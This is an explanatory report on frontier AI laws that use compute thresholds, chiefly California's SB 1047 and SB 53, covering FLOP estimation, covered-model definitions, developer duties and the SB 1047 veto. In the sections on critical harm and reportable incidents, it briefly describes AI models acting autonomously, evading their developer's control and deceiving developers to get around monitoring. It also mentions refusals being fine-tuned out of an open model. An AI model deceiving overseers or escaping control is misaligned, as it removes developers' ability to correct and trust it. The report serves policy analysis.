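# Single-threshold frontier AI laws and the duties they trigger

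## How one measurable line can trigger a set of legal duties

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Only a few companies train such models, and since 2023 several governments have written rules for them. Most of these rules set a numerical threshold for something measurable, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer that crosses the threshold goes from having few duties to having several at once, which might include writing a safety plan, testing for dangerous abilities, protecting the model against theft and reporting to the state when something goes wrong.

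A law's trigger is the measurable condition that activates it, and its duty bundle is the set of obligations that follow. This design appears in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024; SB 53, a lighter law that California enacted in 2025; New York's RAISE Act; and the European Union's AI Act. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" (its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. The three American measures set their main threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

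### Why legislatures draw a line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, calls a threshold a simple decision rule. The rule compares a quantity with a value, and whoever exceeds the value gets more scrutiny. Such rules are common in American law. A business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labor law, and a bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets extra attention from the Federal Reserve. Thresholds spare small firms a burden they might not survive, and they let a regulator with few staff concentrate on the cases that matter most. The line is somewhat arbitrary, because risk mostly rises smoothly and a model just over the line is hardly more dangerous than one just under it.

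If a law were triggered by the danger itself, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, developers might learn too late that it applied to them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. By then a thief may already have the model. Bommasani and colleagues add that a regulator can hardly expect a company to have managed its training data carefully if the company discovers only after deployment that the law applied.

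If a law applied to developers only once they found a dangerous ability, they would also have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise this worry in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, and it seems serious because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. So legislatures use a proxy for dangerous ability that a company can measure early and has no reason to avoid knowing.

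### Compute, cost and revenue

Training compute is the most common stand-in for danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that it is useful because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders such as cloud providers could in principle check it. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, so a developer who cuts compute to avoid the law will generally end up with a weaker one. How closely compute tracks danger is disputed, and Heim and Koessler themselves call it a crude proxy.

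The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. The laws count the total over all of training, which is different from a computer's speed in FLOP per second. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) confused the two when it described the American threshold as 100 septillion calculations each second. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, which comes to about 1.9×10^20 FLOP over a week at that speed. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a week would take about 530,000 of those chips.

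Training cost is the second stand-in. Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. California's legislators added the cost condition because computation keeps getting cheaper, and a compute threshold alone would eventually have covered models well behind the frontier. But two developers can pay quite different prices for the same computation, and Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost hard to calibrate across developers.

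Revenue, by contrast, describes the company rather than the model. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It adds requirements for developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the previous year, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, but a much worse guide to which have a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues warn against generic company-size triggers for this reason. They note that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a hugely influential model while small, and that a giant in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

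Ball and Ramakrishnan nonetheless want the law to target companies. Their example of a trigger is spending $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This answers half of the objection, because it would exclude a carmaker with a small chatbot project, but it would also exclude a small firm with a very capable model.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model is, at bottom, a long list of numbers called parameters. During training the model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Every token costs a predictable amount of arithmetic. Running it forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many,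 so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020).

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13, or 9×10^24 FLOP, which is just under the EU line. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over the line. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 5×10^11 × 4×10^13, or 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which is over the American line and twelve times the EU line.

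Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token. For these, N counts only the active parameters, so a model can take up enormous disk space but need only modest training compute. The formula also leaves out some extra computation that long passages of text require, but this usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The formula gave 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation.

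A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. At 40% of capacity, 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulators because it is simple and lets a company keep its model's design secret.

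Neither method is exact. In the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, the true figure could then be anywhere between 6.3×10^24 and 1.17×10^25, on either side of the EU line. Lawmakers also have to decide what counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, while the EU Act's preamble also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

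### Where the 10^26 figure came from

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models were subject to reporting and to keep that definition up to date (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold was to apply until the Secretary did so. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

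Companies above the line had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behavior. The reporting rule did not prohibit training or releasing a model.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold was meant to leave existing models alone and catch the next generation. State Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, defended it on that ground, saying that testers had already examined existing models for highly hazardous abilities. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold, and ABC News reported in September 2024 that no publicly available model had reached it. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if that turned out to be the size of model that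 could cure cancer.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the number. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, instead calls for classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, and developers take part voluntarily. Because this trigger is based on capability, it can't be applied until there is a model to test.

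### One line or several steps

A law with a single threshold imposes all its duties at that point and adds none above it. Developers of the same size have the same duties whether their model was trained with 1.2×10^26 or 10^28 FLOP. A law with graduated tiers adds duties in steps as the measured quantity rises.

Some proposals for international AI agreements use tiers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would require a license or monitoring above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^27. Under either of these, neither rule would apply to the smaller model above, and the larger one would need a license or monitoring. A third proposal would regulate training from 10^22 FLOP and prohibit it from 10^24, which would prohibit both models.

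The four laws do not fit the single-threshold category perfectly. SB 53 has an extra step for revenue, and the EU Act places some basic duties on general-purpose models below the 10^25 threshold. They still count as single-threshold laws because one threshold triggers the heaviest set of duties, with no further step above it.

A single threshold lets a developer tell early whether the law will apply, and leaves only one number to argue about. But it also means that all the duties begin at once when a developer crosses the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to game the count to stay just below the threshold, and regulators to spend their time auditing it. Tiers would add fewer duties at each step, but lawmakers would have more thresholds to justify and keep current.

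The steps need not all use the same quantity. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter, then testing the model's abilities to decide which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not determine whether a risk is acceptable. If that is right, most of the work under a law with a compute trigger comes after the trigger is met, when somebody has to judge what the particular model can do and what would make it safe enough.

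### Five questions the trigger leaves open

That judgment breaks down into five questions, and they apply to each of the four laws.

1. Which harms count? The answer settles what a developer has to look for. In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that kills or badly injures over 50 people, or that does damage worth more than $1 billion. A developer working from that definition need not examine biased hiring advice, however many people receive it.

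2. What level of capability is dangerous? Passing 10^26 FLOP shows that a model is large. It does not settle how much help with a cyberattack is too much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written their own capability thresholds, which bring in stronger security and deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. If the law leaves the matter to them, two companies with equally capable models may draw the line in different places.

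3. What evidence suffices? A test that finds no dangerous ability means little if the testers barely tried. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to fine-tune and otherwise enhance a model first, so as to bring out everything it can do. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as unsettled which risk evaluations deserve trust.

4. How much residual risk is acceptable? Residual risk is whatever remains after the safeguards are in place, and it is never zero. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. A developer that put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 would not learn from such a framework whether to go ahead.

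5. Who decides on release, and who can check? The company may decide alone, or a regulator may have to approve, as Belfield suggests might eventually happen for high-risk models. Checking requires access, and even the trigger is hard to check: *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that compute rules rest on figures the developers report themselves.

Where a law leaves one of these questions open, the developer has to answer it with reasoning and evidence, called the developer argument. Its most demanding form is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power plant operators have to produce safety cases, and Belfield suggests that AI companies might one day submit one before a large training run.

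A safety case starts with a claim, such as that releasing a model to the public will not meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon. The developer then splits the claim into parts that evidence can support. It might argue that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and cite tests by biologists. If the model has the knowledge, the developer has to argue that its safeguards hold, citing determined attempts to break them that failed, and show that nobody can steal the model and remove the safeguards. If any necessary part of the argument fails, the claim fails too, and a reader can see which part was at fault.

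All four laws require something like a safety case, whether or not they use the term. A company has written much of a safety case once it has documented which catastrophic risks it considered, how it tested for them and why its safeguards are enough. The larger difference may be who reads the document. A nuclear operator submits its safety case to a regulator that can refuse a license. SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and has developers publish their frameworks for anyone to read.

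## California's SB 1047, the vetoed bill that made developers answer for unreasonable risk

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and it would have allowed the state to ask a court to decide whether a developer had judged that risk properly. SB 53 has no such prohibition, though New York's legislature included a similar one in the first version of its RAISE Act.

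Senator Scott Wiener and his colleagues rewrote the bill several times between February and August, and many existing summaries describe drafts. The version that reached Newsom is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

### Which models the bill covered

Under the bill, a model qualified as a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations and its computing cost exceeded $100 million, with both conditions required. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

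The bill's cost calculation excluded salaries and data. Developers had to value their computation at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, whatever they had actually paid and whether they rented or owned the data center. Using a market price addresses much of the complaint that two developers can pay different amounts for the same computation. Developers still made the estimate themselves, and it only had to be reasonable.

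The two conditions interact because the hourly price of a chip determines whether 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. It performs 1.44×10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The prices below are assumptions chosen to show the effect of price.

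| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Condition that decides | Smallest covered training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | Compute | Just over 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | Both | Just over 10^26 |
| $1.25 | $87 million | Cost | About 1.15×10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | Cost | About 1.44×10^26 |

At $2 an hour, a run of 8×10^25 operations costs about $111 million, but the bill would not have covered it because it is too small. A run of 1.1×10^26 operations is large enough, but it would not have been covered at $1.25 an hour because it would cost only about $95 million. The larger model from the previous section, with 500 billion parameters and 1.2×10^26 operations, would have been covered at either price, but not once the price fell to $1.20.

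As computation got cheaper, the cost condition was likely to eventually decide which models the bill covered. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi expected this to happen by 2027. He expected the same of the $10 million condition for fine-tuning, but that looks much less likely. At the same chip speed, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million at $2 an hour and $26 million at $1.25. The price would have to fall below 48 cents before the $10 million condition made any difference.

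### Who could move the line

In June 2024, a California State Assembly committee noted that the 10^26 threshold could prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might make a 10^25 model dangerous, or 10^26 models might prove harmless and a regulator would waste time on them while much larger models existed. The committee's answer was to let a state body revise the threshold.

The final bill required the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, to reset the compute figures for training and fine-tuning by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency did nothing, the original figures would stay in force. It could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

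Once cost became the deciding condition, the agency could still narrow the law by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would achieve nothing, as thezvi pointed out. At $1.25 an hour, training a model with 5×10^25 operations costs about $43 million, so the model would stay outside the law even if the agency halved the threshold. The Assembly committee accepted that the legislature might have to act if cheap models proved capable of great harm. In return, supporters could promise startups that no official would ever extend the law to them.

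### Modified copies

Whoever had trained the original model was supposed to remain responsible for it if later fine-tuning stayed below the bill's compute threshold. The Assembly committee doubted that this was workable. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's own guidance suggested that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000, or one 65-millionth as many. Yet an outsider could add nearly a third of the original compute before becoming responsible for the result.

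The final wording appears to contain a drafting error on this point. The copies for which the original developer is responsible include those fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out the cheap modifications that worried the committee. Thezvi read the bill as making the original developer responsible for them, and a court might well have agreed, since the bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

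### What counted as critical harm

All the main duties were about "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
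- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", but it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains the choice of "ordinary person" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. If a model pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable weapon, the exclusion would not apply just because an expert might have found the same papers.

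The model also had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. If an attacker could have done just as well without the model, the developer was not liable.

### Duties before training

A developer had to do three main things before the first training run began.

The developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, with security that matched the risk. The bill mentioned attackers with great skill and resources, which in practice include foreign intelligence services.

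The developer had to be able to shut the model down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy under the developer's control. The duty did not cover copies on other people's computers, though opponents said it would put an end to open models, which anyone can download. Developers of open models could therefore comply, but the rule was much weaker for those models because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

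The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe protections that would amount to reasonable care if the developer carried them out, in terms specific enough for an outsider to check. It also had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, an explanation of how those tests accounted for people later modifying the model or using it to build another, and the conditions under which the developer would order a shutdown.

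The bill would then have required the developer to follow its protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. The state attorney general could have demanded the full version.

Earlier drafts would also have required developers to specify their tests before training. Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, objected in a July letter that a training run can last for months and that nobody can list every test in advance. The August amendments moved the detailed record of testing to before release.

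### Duties before use or release

After training a model, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests and results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

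SB 1047 would also have barred developers from making a covered model available to the public or to customers if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The prohibition applied to use as well as release. Training and testing were exempt, but a company that used a new model to write its own software would have had to do the assessment first, even if no customer ever used the model. A rule covering only release would have left a serious gap, because a developer might use its strongest model internally for months before selling it.

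SB 1047 would not have automatically kept a model with a dangerous ability off the market. If a model could help design a pathogen, the developer could have argued that its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. That argument is much harder to make for an open model, because anyone who downloads it can try to remove the safeguards. The sponsors' guide, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, explains that a developer could have released a model openly after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked highly hazardous abilities.

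### Audits, reports and penalties

From January 1, 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would see the unredacted documents and write a report, which the developer would publish in redacted form. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have to sign a yearly statement of compliance, the first within 30 days of release.

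The bill gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. Reportable incidents included theft of the model, a critical failure of its controls, and the model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Anthropic had asked for 15 days, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

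The bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. The requirement applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The bill would have forbidden developers to stop employees from warning the state about unreasonable risks, or to punish them for it.

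The attorney general could bring a civil case for any violation, but large fines applied only to violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first fine could reach 10% of the market cost of the computation used in training, and later fines could reach 30%. For a training run worth $139 million, that is about $14 million and $42 million. Both are small next to a harm of $500 million, so most of the financial threat came from damages, including punitive damages, which the attorney general could also seek. Private citizens could not sue, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024).

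The bill would have let the state seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, before a disaster happened. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would have been high. Even so, this was the part of the bill that could have stopped a dangerous release, since fines and damages could only have made a developer more careful beforehand.

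### How a court would have judged reasonable care

Until August 2024, the bill called for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final version called for reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Reasonable care is what a sensible person would do in the circumstances, weighing the danger against the burden of the precaution. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe despite careful work would not have been negligent, just as a driver who hits someone despite driving carefully is not.

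The change greatly weakens one well-known objection. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody can be certain a frontier model "cannot enable critical harm". The blog post *SB 1047* agrees, but replies that the amended bill did not require certainty.

Even without SB 1047, developers owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, as the legal publication Lawfare explains, and they may have to pay if their negligence causes physical harm or property damage. Kohler and Klaus (2024) conclude in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill mostly spelled out how to meet this existing standard. I think that is right about the standard, but the bill would have added a good deal beyond it by requiring developers to write down their reasoning in advance, giving a public official clear authority to sue, and allowing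 a court to issue an order before anyone was hurt.

The bill listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None was conclusive, so a developer could not win simply by showing that it had done what everyone else did. American negligence law already works this way. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts look to reasonable practice, not merely common practice. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios.

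Suppose the developer of the 1.2×10^26 model publishes it openly after biologists report that it refuses their dangerous requests. Someone then fine-tunes the refusals away and uses the model to make a pathogen that kills many people. The court would ask whether a careful developer would have tested the model with its refusals removed. The protocol had to explain how testing dealt with modifications, so a developer that had skipped this test would have a weak defense, and a weaker one if its competitors had done it. But if the developer had run those tests with competent people, found that the model gave little useful help, and kept the records, it might have won the case even though it was wrong about the model.

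Judges would have had little precedent to follow. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts need to adapt negligence law to these models. He proposes, among other changes, borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. That would help a plaintiff who can show what a model did but not which training step went wrong.

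### The dispute over acting before harm

In its July letter, Anthropic proposed instead that companies be required to publish a protocol and be honest about it, with the state having no say over the contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models, it argued, could easily do worse.

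The legislature went about halfway toward meeting Anthropic's requests. It dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and limited the large fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. In a second letter, in August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. It still worried that courts could issue injunctions before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to measure something as loose as reasonable care.

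Kohler and Klaus report a related criticism, that audits would standardize a young field before best practices existed. They think audits could instead help better standards develop. The bill also let developers reject an auditor's recommendations. Thezvi had the opposite worry to Anthropic's. He found it "rather scary" to save serious fines for after large harms. If a harm kills thousands of people, compensation comes too late for them and may exceed what the company can pay.

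### What the bill left to the developer

The bill addressed only one of the five questions that a compute trigger leaves open in any detail, the one about harms. It set no level at which a capability became dangerous, so a developer would have had to decide for itself how much help with a cyberattack made a model "reasonably capable" of enabling a critical harm.

The bill required developers to use tests that others could repeat and that accounted for modifications to the model, but it did not specify a particular test or a passing score. Developers had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, though they did not have to follow them.

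The bill allowed any residual risk that was not "unreasonable", but it set no probability for that standard. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement, which a court could later read, assessing the risk that the protocol might not be enough even if the developer followed it perfectly.

Under the bill, the developer would have decided whether to release a model, without needing any agency's approval. So the developer would have written the whole argument, from the definition of a dangerous capability to the conclusion that the model was safe enough, though a court could have found that argument inadequate.

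Parts of SB 1047 might not have survived in court. The law firm Gibson Dunn thought the required assessments could violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak, and that the bill could be challenged for regulating developers with no stated connection to California.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI and might have to act without Congress. His main objection was to the bill's trigger, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model doing basic tasks, and did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

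Supporters did not believe that the size objection was Newsom's real reason. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom had worried in public about a "chilling effect" on the industry. Thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said there were very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping it easy for startups to enter the market. Another supporter, Michael Cohen, suggested starting with the largest models and extending the law later.

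Newsom's point about small models deserves an answer, whatever his motives. Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold for biological models, which suggests that size alone was never a sufficient test. The natural remedy would be to add a second trigger for specialized models, though a law that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having for the ones it catches. But Cohen's plan to extend the law later would have needed new legislation, because the agency could not change the $100 million condition.

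The objection about use is weaker, at least for the harms in this bill. Thezvi replied that a sufficiently general model can be put to almost any use once it is public, and that its developer has little control over which. Someone may ask a model sold for customer service to help with a nerve agent, and rules for hospitals or power companies would not reach that person. The bill required the developer to assess the model as a whole, not task by task, and gave customers no new duties when they used it for basic tasks such as answering emails.

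On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that the state would develop guardrails with a group of experts. KQED reported that the group included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had opposed the bill.

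## California's SB 53 and the framework each large developer writes for itself

SB 53, which became law a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, relies mostly on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they deal with catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developers.

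The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, begins at section 22757.10 of California's Business and Professions Code. The legislation archive AGORA reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Newsom signed the act on September 29, 2025, with an effective date of January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

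### One compute line and one revenue line

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Without the word "integer", a developer could do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers and leave it out of the count.

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification. Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and then uses 3×10^25 more on reinforcement learning. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total is 1.1×10^26, so the company has a frontier model.

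The rule is less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a startup uses 10^24 operations to adapt an open model whose developer used 1.2×10^26. The adapted model probably counts as a frontier model, since the total includes the original training run. But the startup is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that the developer "has used, or intends to use", and the startup used less than 1% of the total. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted the legislature to make clear that the original developer isn't responsible for copies that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the enacted text has no such clause.

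A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, and the revenue can come from any business. An AI lab with no sales is therefore large if a search company with more than $500 million in revenue owns it. An independent lab with $300 million in revenue is not large, even if it raised $5 billion from investors, because investment isn't revenue. A company that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the duties of a large developer in January 2027.

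SB 53 only partly fits the description of a single-threshold law. A developer that passes only the compute threshold has a fairly limited set of duties, and most of the law applies only to developers that pass both thresholds. *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the result a "two-tiered system".

### Which developers owe which duties

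| Subject | Every frontier developer | Added for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on releasing a model | Basic facts about the model and its intended uses | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework |
| Safety incidents | Report them to the state | Nothing further |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | None about following the framework either |
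| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Write, publish, follow and review it |
| Risk from internal use | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments |
| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic transparency report contains almost nothing about danger. A smaller frontier developer has to give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page anyway. The statute requires risk summaries only from large developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes them as part of every frontier developer's report.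 Any frontier developer can put the information in a system card, the longer document many companies already publish with a new model.

The trade groups complained that the bill's requirements depended on the developer's size rather than the model's risk. They quoted Bommasani and colleagues' warning that small companies can build powerful models. The lighter tier partly addresses this, because a small company with a frontier model still has to report incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller one that illegally hides an incident.

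A developer must publish the release report when it makes a model available to others for use, modification or copying, but not when it gives outsiders access mainly for testing. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

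These summaries are confidential. The trade groups worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal them, and the act requires the office to limit access to staff who need it. But confidentiality also means outside researchers can't check whether a company has overlooked something, even though its most capable model may be one it hasn't yet released.

The employee protections cover people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report reasonable evidence of a violation, or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without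 the report. Large developers must also give monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses the anonymous channel.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

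- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The human oversight requirement leaves a considerable gap. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid that causes $2 billion in damage. People supervised the model throughout, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition unless the model also evaded someone's control. SB 1047 covered models that gave precise instructions for such attacks. A July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee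 on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The words "single incident" narrow the definition too. If a model stole $2 million from each of a thousand companies, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might well treat the thefts as a thousand incidents. The July version also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have fit this case much better.

The law excludes risks from information that people can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and losses in the value of a company's shares.

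### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
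- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only one of these that a developer has to report before any harm occurs. Theft and loss of control count only when someone dies or is injured. The harm from a catastrophic risk can be purely financial, but the definition of that risk covers financial damage only above $1 billion. A model that escaped its developer's control and did $300 million of damage without hurting anyone would therefore seem to fall outside the list.

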